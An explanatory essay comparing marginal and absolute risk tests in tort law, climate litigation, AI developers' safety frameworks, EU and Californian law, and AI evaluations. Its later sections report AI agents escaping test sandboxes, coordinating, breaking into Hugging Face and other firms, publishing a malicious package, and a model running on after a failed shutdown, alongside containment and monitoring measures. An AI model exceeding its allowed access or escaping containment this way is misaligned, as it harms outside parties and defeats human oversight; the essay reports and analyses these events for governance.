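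Small risks can matter a lot when people take them often. In a 1984 chapter, Parfit warns nuclear engineers against ignoring a one-in-a-million daily chance that a component will fail catastrophically. With 100 reactors that each had 1,000 such components, the chance of a catastrophe within ten days would be about 63%. Shrader-Frechette (1987) argues that engineers' probabilistic risk assessment handles allegedly imperceptible effects on many people better than Parfit's approach.

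### How courts deal with more than one cause

Courts usually begin with the "but for" test, which is a marginal test applied to one past event. The defendant's conduct counts as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. In the English case *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), a hospital doctor negligently failed to examine a man who had drunk tea containing arsenic. The man would have died even with treatment, so the hospital was not liable for his death.

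The but-for test fails when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Removing just one fire would not have saved the house, so neither counts as a cause under the test. In *Kingston v Chicago and North Western Railway* (1927), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held a railway liable for the whole loss after its fire had joined another of unknown origin. The court was prepared to accept that the railway might have a defence if the other fire was natural or much larger, but the railway would have had to prove that.

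Lawyers have proposed a different test for such cases, called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré developed the idea, and Richard Wright later named it. Under this test, an event is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the harm. The first fire, dry wood and a steady wind were together enough to burn the house, but the wood and wind alone were not. The same is true of the second fire, so both fires are causes.

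Williams and colleagues at GovAI give an example with more contributors. A worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. No single mine could have prevented the illness by taking precautions. But any two exposures form a sufficient set, and each is necessary to that set, so all five are causes under NESS.

NESS counts only conditions that actually existed as causes. If the rival publishes too, both publications can be causes of an attack, but if the rival only would have published, just the researcher's can be. Even a correct prediction that the rival would have published does not make the researcher's publication any less of a cause.

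Under NESS, even a tiny contribution can also count as a cause. If it takes 100 litres of water to ruin a floor and 500 arrive, each litre is a necessary part of some set of 100. The American Law Institute's *Restatement* of tort law therefore excludes trivial contributions from liability.

A different problem arises when nobody can tell which source caused the harm. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had negligently exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma. Nobody could show whose asbestos was responsible, so the workers could not satisfy the but-for test against any one employer. The House of Lords decided that materially increasing the risk was enough to make each employer liable.

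An actor can be liable even if it did not increase the risk by much. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held an employer liable for a woman's mesothelioma although asbestos exposure at work had raised her risk by 18% over the risk from asbestos in the general environment. By contrast, an AI developer that applied a marginal test might treat an 18% rise over a low background risk as too small to matter.

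English courts treat *Fairchild* as a narrow exception, so it does not make people liable for every risk they add. An attacker's deliberate crime may also break the legal link between a publisher and the victim. Williams and colleagues suggest that AI companies could face liability where several models contribute to the same harm, but they have not done a full legal analysis. They add that a company which recognises a risk, introduces safeguards and later weakens them to match a competitor would find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

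### Would someone else's coal replace it?

In disputes over new mines and oil wells, courts have to consider substitution before the harm happens. A company or government agency often argues that if this coal stays in the ground, customers will buy the same amount elsewhere and emissions will not change. If a project causes emissions E and other suppliers would replace a share s of its output with equally polluting fuel, then:

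emissions added by the project = E × (1 − s)

The added emissions are zero only if the replacement rate is 100%. At a rate of 80%, a project that emits 38 million tonnes would still add 7.6 million tonnes.

In *WildEarth Guardians v BLM* (2017), a federal appeals court rejected the US Bureau of Land Management's argument that refusing coal leases in Wyoming would make no real difference to emissions because other mines would supply the coal. The agency had approved leases containing about two billion tons. The court reasoned that removing so much coal from the market would probably raise its price, which would give power companies a reason to burn less of it. It found that the agency had offered little more than its own assertion that other mines could replace the coal at a comparable price. The court ordered the agency to redo the analysis but did not cancel the leases.

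*Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019) concerned a proposed mine in New South Wales that would produce coal for making steel. Its total emissions would have been about 38 million tonnes, mostly from other people burning the coal. The company argued that mines elsewhere would take its place if it were refused. Chief Judge Brian Preston found no convincing evidence that replacement mines would go ahead and supply this coal. He added that a harmful project should not be approved because a hypothetical one would have the same effects. He refused the mine for this and other reasons, including its effects on the landscape and the local community.

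Courts in Queensland had earlier accepted the substitution argument. In *Hancock Coal v Kelly* (2014), the Land Court considered a large mine that would sell coal to power stations. It accepted evidence that the power stations would burn as much coal without the mine, because other suppliers would meet the demand. The state's Court of Appeal let the finding stand in 2016. The Land Court reached a similar conclusion about Adani's Carmichael mine in 2015.

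The Queensland court accepted general evidence about demand and alternative supply as sufficient, without requiring the company to identify a particular replacement mine. Preston wanted evidence about the replacements themselves, while the American court focused on price. The Queensland approach had changed by 2022, when the Land Court, in *Waratah Coal v Youth Verdict*, did not accept that another large coal mine would make no difference to emissions and recommended that the government refuse the mine.

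A researcher who argues that others would have caused the same harm could face similar demands for evidence. That evidence might be general, such as many groups working on the same problem, or more specific, such as a particular group that has the method and plans to release it.

### What has to be assessed at all

Sometimes people dispute whether an assessment must include other people's later acts. *Finch v Surrey County Council* (2024) concerned a developer's plan to produce oil in southern England. The developer's environmental assessment counted about 140,000 tonnes of emissions from the site but left out the roughly 10 million tonnes from burning the oil. The UK Supreme Court ruled by three votes to two that the assessment should have included the emissions from burning, because it was inevitable that someone would burn the oil. The decision did not depend on evidence about whether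 other oil would have been burned instead. The council could still approve the project after a proper assessment.

The US Supreme Court took a narrower view in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v Eagle County* (2025). A federal agency had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah that would carry crude oil. The court held that the agency did not have to assess the effects of additional drilling or refining, because these were separate projects that it did not regulate. The agency therefore needed no evidence about whether other oil would replace the railway's oil. The court also told judges to give agencies substantial deference, which may make it harder to challenge a weak substitution claim like the one in *WildEarth*.

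These environmental law rulings do not bind an evaluator deciding whether to publish a tool. But an evaluator who adopted the American approach could leave out what attackers later do with the tool, which usually accounts for most of the risk.

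## Which test do AI developers' policies and AI laws apply?

Most AI developers use both marginal and absolute tests. They set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, often by comparing what people can do with a model to what they could do without it, and some reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor's are weaker. Under the European Union's code for advanced AI, developers judge whether a model's risk is acceptable in itself. California law mostly holds companies to whatever test they have published.

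A company publishes its test in a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic released the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies had followed by early 2026, according to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. (RSP stands for Responsible Scaling Policy, the name of Anthropic's framework.)

### How Anthropic's promise became conditional

Anthropic began with an absolute test. It promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. It listed capability thresholds and the safeguards each one required, instead of expressing "acceptable" as a probability.

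The 2023 policy had one narrow exception, under which Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund quote the policy's example, in which a clearly bad actor is developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent, and AI would help to stop it. An ordinary competitor with poor safeguards would not have met this description.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the exception with a much broader clause, which appears as a footnote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Under this clause, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic justified this by marginal risk, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".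 If it lowered its safeguards, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

This clause used a competitor as the baseline. The baseline was partly a forecast, because the competitor only had to be on track to pass the threshold. Anthropic did not have to prove to anyone else that the competitor's safeguards were worse. The clause also depended on the assumption that Anthropic's added risk would be small, which is true only if the harms from the two companies' models overlap.

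The clause mattered because version 2.2 otherwise required Anthropic to withdraw a model from use, pause training or even delete the model's weights if it could not put the required safeguards or adequate temporary measures in place.

Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, dropped Anthropic's promise to reach an acceptable level of risk regardless of what other developers did. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security strong enough to resist theft by a state, for example, is now a recommendation. Williams and Freund observe that this reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to promise strong future safeguards that it could lower if competitors did less, whereas it now promises weaker ones and will adopt stronger ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. The change did not lower any safeguards already in place.

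### What Anthropic must do before using a marginal argument

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that the risks from Anthropic's systems are "relatively lower" given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". This definition is looser than subtracting one risk from another, because "relatively lower" could mean a small increase in the world's risk or a small share of a large total. Calling the other systems' risks unavoidable also assumes that nobody can reduce them, although regulation or an agreement might.

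Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each type of threat, it must analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Its promise to admit significant absolute risks, mentioned earlier, applies to these reports.

Further duties apply if Anthropic concludes that the absolute risk from the whole industry is high and it relies partly on a marginal argument to go ahead. It must then also report:

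- how its present and future models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how that comparison affected its risk assessment
- any benefits of keeping its existing models or building more capable ones
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve each report. If a marginal argument plays "a major role" in the decision, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The trust is an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to its policy. An argument that played only a minor role would trigger the four disclosures but not the extra approval. The policy does not define the difference between a major and a minor role.

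Anthropic therefore has to make the case for its own models, and its own leaders judge whether the case is good enough. Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and the report omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The trust can also ask for a review, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not for the August 2026 report. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the February report's section on automated research, although this review was not compulsory.

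### Promises that depend on competitors

Version 3.4 also contains promises that apply only in certain competitive situations. In the table, "highly capable" means that a model has passed the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Evidence needed | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
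| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make such an argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, with delays if needed |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is significantly better and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

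Neither promise to delay covers a close race against a careless rival, where the pressure to cut corners is likely to be greatest. If Anthropic cannot tell how careful its competitors are, it also lacks the evidence that would oblige it to delay. A stricter policy could require Anthropic to delay unless it had strong evidence that a competitor was close behind and careless. The company does say it would strongly consider pausing in situations the table leaves out.

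### Two baselines inside the thresholds

One threshold in version 3.4 concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if a well-funded team with recent PhD graduates could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. According to a footnote, "otherwise" means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023, the frozen baseline mentioned earlier.

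Anthropic recommends that developers whose models pass the threshold make a strong argument that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, but it gives no date or rival model for the comparison. A developer could compare the risk with 2023 when deciding whether a model is dangerous, then with the present day when deciding whether its safeguards are sufficient.

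A model passes Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also passed if AI progress becomes twice as fast and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic defines "twice as fast" as two years' normal progress in one. For example, if the effective scale of models (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) normally grows ninefold a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at double speed.

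People discussing the policy asked what would happen if AI tools greatly accelerated research while something else slowed it down. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut yearly growth from ninefold to threefold, but AI tools bring it back to ninefold. Ninefold growth is two threefold increases in a row, so the tools have doubled the speed of progress compared with what it would have been without them, even though progress is no faster than in the past.

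In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that this would not pass the threshold. Progress must be twice as fast as both the rate expected without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate seen before AI helped. Anthropic explained that it intends the threshold to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that the forces slowing research might continue to cancel out the help from AI. The risk is that the chip shortage could end suddenly, in which case growth could jump from ninefold to 81-fold. A test based on the counterfactual would have given an earlier warning, but it would have depended on an estimate of progress without AI that nobody could check.

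### What the Risk Reports have argued

Anthropic has mostly stated its conclusions as absolute risks. In a 2025 pilot report, it found a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. In a report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, it rated the overall risk as very low but higher than for earlier models.

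The same is true of the part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) that deals with misaligned models. It rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. All eight are about Anthropic's own models and safeguards or its analysis of the threats. None depends on what competitors have released, so the argument would be no stronger or weaker if Anthropic were the only AI company. Mowshowitz says the report also estimates marginal risk, but a company that believes its absolute risk is low has little need to justify itself with a marginal estimate.

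The need could grow if the ratings keep rising. The extra disclosures also depend on the whole industry's risk, which could be high even if Anthropic still rated its own risk as low.

### Other developers' policies

Five other large developers published frameworks in 2025 that make some use of comparisons.

| Framework | Baseline | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The tools of 2021 for its biological threshold, and a competitor's safeguards for adjusting its own | That it meets four conditions before relaxing safeguards |
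| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | The protections that other organisations adopt | No stated standard of proof |
| Meta, February 2025 | Other ways to carry out the same attack | That the model would not "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, or that safeguards deal with the risk |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Current tools and information, including open-weight models | The results of a risk assessment that considers what the model adds |
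| Amazon, February 2025 | Other publicly available research and tools | That the model gives no "material uplift" beyond these, or that its safeguards are adequate |

OpenAI's clause, in its *Preparedness Framework*, was the most detailed. The company could relax its safeguards only if it:

- rigorously confirmed that another developer had released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards
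- judged that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledged the change
- kept its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shared information to support that claim

The second condition is a marginal test, and it is usually the hardest to meet. In the earlier example of five companies with equal numbers of attackers, four block 95% of dangerous requests and one blocks 70%. If one of the four lowered its rate to 71%, it would still block more than the weakest company, but the share of all dangerous requests that succeed would rise from 10% to 14.8%, assuming no attackers switch companies.

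Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It reasoned that the safeguards would protect society effectively only if all the relevant organisations used them. This reasoning makes most sense for theft, since a thief who can't steal one company's model may steal an equally good one elsewhere. But Google DeepMind set no conditions like OpenAI's, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was relying on this warning.

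Meta's phrase "uniquely enable" creates a problem like the one with the two killers. If two companies release equally dangerous models on the same day, each can say that its model isn't unique. Meta also had a lower threshold for models that significantly help with an attack without making it possible, and it would not release those models without reducing the risk. Its strictest response, stopping development, was for models that met the "unique" test.

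Amazon's baseline depends on whether rival chatbots count as "publicly available tools". In the trial described earlier by Amazon's researchers, the comparison group had an ordinary search engine, so in practice the company used a stricter baseline than its wording might allow. Microsoft's wording is clearer because it expressly includes open-weight models.

### Has anyone used these clauses?

No developer appears to have announced that it was lowering safeguards under a competitor clause. OpenAI would have had to announce this publicly. Williams and Freund treat using the old clause as something Anthropic could have done instead of rewriting its policy.

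Changing a policy is often easier than using an exception in it, because a company that uses an exception has to meet its conditions, while a change to the policy can remove them. Detailed conditions like OpenAI's therefore offer little protection if the policy is easy to amend. Anthropic's board can approve changes after consulting the trust, and the company must publish them by the day they take effect. The Future of Life Institute found that four leading developers have already weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

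### The companies' reasoning and their critics

Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones may set the pace. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a broader counterfactual claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that the company's founders believed it could lower the overall risk from AI compared with a world without Anthropic.

Amodei calls the mechanism a "race to the top". Anthropic publishes safety methods that others can copy, and its good practices attract staff and customers. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. This is plausible, but the evidence is Amodei's own account, and nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic. Amodei also concedes that being ahead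 gives the company more influence but speeds up the whole field. The net effect could be good or bad.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence as well as to improve safety, and encourages others to do both. Mowshowitz considers even the best safety practices badly inadequate, and so doesn't think the safety improvements justify the racing. Amodei accepts that a company can still influence others from second place, though less. This weakens the case for staying in front, but it doesn't show how much influence a company would lose by slowing down.

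Williams and Freund are more sympathetic. They think the collective action problem is real and doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused under the old policy. They also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, because passing one would require costly safeguards or a pause. If Anthropic had relied on its competitor clause instead, it would have had a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They prefer a company that openly says what it won't do.

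They mainly worry that the new honesty may have few consequences. A company that broke a promise to pause would face public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, but they expect a much weaker reaction if a company admits in a report that a risk is unacceptable and then justifies deployment anyway. They also think Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises without giving up much, such as requiring the board's approval for models above a certain capability level. They argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for laws that bind everyone.

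Amodei's essay partly answers this last criticism by proposing US legislation on risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and the overall pace of development.

### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

That same month, Anthropic chose on its own to delay some training and deployment. On November 30, Amodei described several delays, which some news reports conflated. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had postponed the main training of its next model until at least January. Anthropic had also delayed the full use of another model by its own staff. And it had paused the general release of new frontier models because the classifiers that detect misuse "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic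 announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

This reason is closer to an absolute test than a marginal one, because Amodei compared the classifiers with what the models needed, not with what competitors were using. Amodei described Anthropic's actions as voluntary and unilateral, and said no security incident had prompted the training delay.

The pause shows that Anthropic can hold back for a while without a law or a formal agreement, which is evidence against any claim that competition makes this impossible. The immediate cost to investors also seems to have been small. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. But one morning's trading is weak evidence of the long-term cost of falling behind.

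It was also an easy test in some respects. The training delay could be as short as six weeks. OpenAI, a major competitor, had delayed training its most powerful models in September, and its leaders called for limits on AI development on the same day as Amodei, so not every rival was pushing ahead while Anthropic paused. The test would be harder if Anthropic's classifiers were still inadequate after several months and a competitor had released a better model with weak safeguards.

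A voluntary pause also differs from a promise to pause, because Anthropic decides for itself when its classifiers are good enough and outsiders can't hold it to a date or a standard. After earlier slowdowns that year, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that temporary pauses were a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

Anthropic's plans for a waiting period follow the same collective reasoning. Amodei wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own.

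### The US report on open models

The NTIA's 2024 report on open-weight models was an early official use of marginal risk in AI policy. It compared open models with closed models and with other existing technologies, such as search engines. This baseline included other AI models, so it shifted as they changed.

The report put the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions. The agency found too little evidence to justify limits on open models at that time, or to rule out future limits. Its recommendation to monitor the models was not legally binding. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had requested the report, so the report is now mainly of historical interest.

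### The EU Code of Practice

Developers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's chapter on safety and security covers the most advanced models, which the act treats as posing "systemic risk".

A company that signs must set criteria for deciding whether each systemic risk from its model is acceptable. The criteria must include measurable tiers based at least partly on the model's capabilities, and the company must justify the criteria and leave a margin for error. It may develop, release or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. This is an absolute test of one company's work, so a competitor's equally dangerous model would not by itself make the risk acceptable. Each company proposes its own limit, since the EU does not set a number, and explains it to the AI Office,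 the part of the European Commission that oversees these models.

A developer can skip some requirements, including independent outside evaluation, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must generally have passed a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, or have been on the market before the code appeared. The developer must show that the new model creates no materially different dangers and scores no more than negligibly higher on relevant tests. It must also know the reference model's design and safeguards in detail. A company will usually have this knowledge of its own earlier models but not of a competitor's closed model.

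This limits some of the problems with comparing one release with the last, because the older model normally has to pass an absolute test first. The exception is weaker for models that were on the market before the code, since being on sale does not show that a model was safe. Developers still can't use such a model as a reference if they have reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

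The code's security rules use a different baseline. A developer does not have to meet them for a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model. A thief would gain little from stealing a model when a better one is free to download. The baseline rises whenever a more capable open-weight model is released. The exemption is sensible if the open model is better at everything that matters to an attacker, but less so if the stolen model is unusually good at, say, designing viruses despite being worse overall. The exemption covers only security, so the developer must still judge whether the model's risks are acceptable.

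### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of behaviour, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

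Because this definition uses the word "contribute", a developer whose model materially helped an attacker would probably find it hard to avoid the definition by showing that the attacker could have used a different model.

The law doesn't count a risk as catastrophic if it comes from a model giving out information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model). The baseline therefore includes today's websites, books and papers, but not other companies' chatbots. It changes as people publish more, but one AI company can't lower the standard for the others by releasing a model with weak safeguards.

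The exclusion also covers only information, not the practical help that a model gives when an experiment goes wrong. It might not cover clear instructions that a model compiled from facts in fifty papers, because they might not be in "a substantially similar form" to the published information. The law sets no procedure for proving that information is available elsewhere. The developer would first judge this itself when assessing its risks, and might have to defend that judgement if the state's attorney general sued.

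SB 53 does not set a maximum level of risk. A large developer chooses its own thresholds in a published framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the law, including a failure to follow that framework. If the framework lets the company relax its safeguards when a competitor's are weaker, a company that does so is still following its framework. The company can also change the framework if it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic uses a separate document for its legal duties, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically be a breach of SB 53.

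## What do the two tests say about evaluations and red-teaming?

Evaluations and red-teaming can add risk in four ways. A test can cause harm while it runs, produce dangerous material that later leaks, teach attackers something once it is published, or yield a score that developers compete to raise. People justify each risk with a different claim about what would have happened anyway. This kind of claim is least convincing for harm during testing, where a fixed, absolute standard works better than a marginal comparison.

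| How the work adds risk | What people say would happen anyway | Is this convincing? |
|---|---|---|
| The test itself causes harm | The developer would release the model anyway | Rarely, because the tester could run the same test in better isolation |
| Dangerous material leaks | Attackers could get the same material elsewhere | Sometimes, if the test used a model and safeguards already open to the public |
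| Publication informs attackers | Someone else would find and publish it soon | Often for simple tricks, seldom for rare expertise |
| The score becomes a target | Developers would improve the same skill anyway | Usually for popular skills, less so for skills nobody had measured |

### Tests that reached outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) got out of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents were working on a test called ExploitGym, in which they attack software to retrieve a hidden answer. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Agents stuck on these tasks got past the controls that isolated them, shared what they found, and searched other organisations' systems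 for solutions. Early accounts suggested that one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face, but an independent investigation put the number at about 700 over six days, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

OpenAI had some warning in late May, when one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the May observations were, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, three days before OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm.

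The news prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs. *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests* (Moyo, 2026) reports that three Claude models had reached the systems of three organisations, in incidents going back to April. An outside partner had helped run the tests, and a configuration error had left the internet open in environments that were supposed to be sealed. According to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026), one model got into a working database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September, and Meta has also reported a test that reached real organisations.

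OpenAI then had a second escape on September 20, when an internal research model gained limited internet access during training. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

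### "The model would be deployed anyway"

An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage in the July incident. It ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public models because the company wanted to learn what its models could do. Releasing a different model with stronger safeguards would not have exposed Hugging Face to the same danger. OpenAI therefore can't argue that the harm would have happened anyway because a model this capable would soon be in public use.

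The argument is also weak for a model nearly ready for release. Developers test such a model partly to decide whether to release it, so a developer who treats the release as certain has assumed the outcome of that decision. Harm during testing also mostly adds to later harm, just as the accidents at Krueger's two careless laboratories add up. For example, a break-in at one company in July doesn't prevent one at another company in December.

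An evaluation should be compared with the same evaluation in better isolation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an evaluation prevents 0.3 percentage points of risk by catching dangerous models before release, but adds 0.05 points because the model might escape. Compared with no evaluation, it lowers the risk by 0.25 points and easily passes a marginal test. But if better isolation would cut the risk of escape to 0.005 points, weak containment adds 0.045 points with no safety benefit. OpenAI and Anthropic both had the option of isolating their evaluations more strictly.

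### Why a fixed standard fits containment

A marginal test with this baseline can show that one environment is worse than another, but not how much isolation is enough. Rivals' practice is a poor guide to that, because three leading developers had reported escapes by the end of the summer, and each could have called its own containment normal for the industry.

A fixed limit suits this problem because each developer controls its own test environments and can meet the limit whatever its rivals do. It also suits the problem because the people at risk are outsiders who have not agreed to take part, like those who live near a nuclear plant. If one developer seals its tests, its models stop breaking into other people's systems, even if a rival's models don't. The usual objection to absolute limits, that holding back achieves nothing if others carry on, therefore has little force here.

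The limit has to apply to a whole programme of testing, because the risk from each run is tiny. If each of Anthropic's first three incidents came from a single run, about one run in 47,000 led to an escape. At that rate, another 141,000 runs would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one more. To bring that chance down to 1%, the rate would have to be about one in 14 million. These figures assume that runs are independent, but a single configuration error can affect many runs at once, so the true risk could be quite different.

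Nobody can confirm a rate of one in 14 million by waiting for accidents, so a practical standard has to specify how developers build and run the environment. OpenAI set out rules of this kind in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026 after a two-week pause in some training. The company said that no single failure should be enough to give a model unauthorised access to the internet. It aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, it expected staff to pause the work if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes.

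The September escape shows why a written rule is not enough: the alert came in half the target time, but the model was still running two and a half hours later. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described stronger measures. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, has its strongest models continually test the containment, and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The 35-second limit is a good example of an absolute standard because anyone with access can time it.

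Strict containment has drawbacks. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and said the new security rules had caused long delays. A small outside evaluator might not be able to afford the monitoring. Cutting off the internet can also make a test less realistic, since many agents will use the internet once they are released. The delays also affect safety research, although OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work into the new environments first.

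### Does the law cover a test?

The European Commission has taken an interest in these incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office considered these insufficient and formally requested information on security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. In December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

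Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover these cases. The act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. On this reading, a developer could break the act by releasing a model with poor safeguards, but not by letting the same model escape from a test. People familiar with the matter take the opposing view that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

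The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though that phrase seems to describe planned trials better than accidents. It also may not apply to a model that was already on sale at the time of the test. Other laws, such as those on computer crime and negligence, still apply to testing.

Whichever reading is correct, an exemption for research makes more sense when the research stays in the laboratory. The exemption is meant to let people experiment without treating every prototype as a product, but if a test damages a stranger's systems, the harm is the same whether the model is a prototype or a product. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with EU and Californian law, has a similar gap. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but it covers internal models only in some cases.

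### Contractors without filters

People who test or train a model often need access that the public doesn't have, and granting it can weaken safeguards for far more people than intended. As mentioned earlier, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its biological-weapons filters had not run for eleven months on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had this access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges.

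The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged conversations, so reviewers had nothing to look at. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors lacked checks that could have kept out an attacker. Anthropic acknowledged that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of them.

Anthropic later used a model to search every message people had sent in those eleven months. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from other deliberate red-teaming, which left 62. This is some reassurance, but an automated search can miss an attacker who split a plan into innocent-looking questions.

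The counterfactual argument, that an attacker among the contractors could have used another model, might hold for a contractor who knew how to remove the safeguards from a good open-weight model. For others, the alternative was the public version of Claude, with its classifiers on, so the missing filters gave them access they would not otherwise have had. Even a tiny share of bad actors matters in a group this large. If one person in 100,000 wanted to build such a weapon, there would be about a 39% chance that 50,000 contractors included at least one.

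Anthropic had also decided that these models needed classifiers. That was a judgement about absolute risk, and it should have applied to contractors too. Some red-teamers need a model without filters, but a developer can limit that access to a few people it has vetted itself, and log everything they do.

### When test material leaks

A test of dangerous abilities can leave behind dangerous questions, model answers and transcripts. OpenAI says that in the July incident, agents copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face's systems into a public dataset. Evaluators now have to consider that the model under test might leak test material, as well as a careless employee or an outside thief.

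Testers often argue that attackers could get the same material elsewhere. This is fairly convincing when a red-teamer gets an answer from a public model with its ordinary safeguards on, because an attacker could send the same request, but much less so when the model was unreleased or the tester switched the safeguards off. Selecting the answers can also add risk, because a red-team file may contain the ten that experts found most useful out of thousands, and an attacker with the same model would not know which ten they were.

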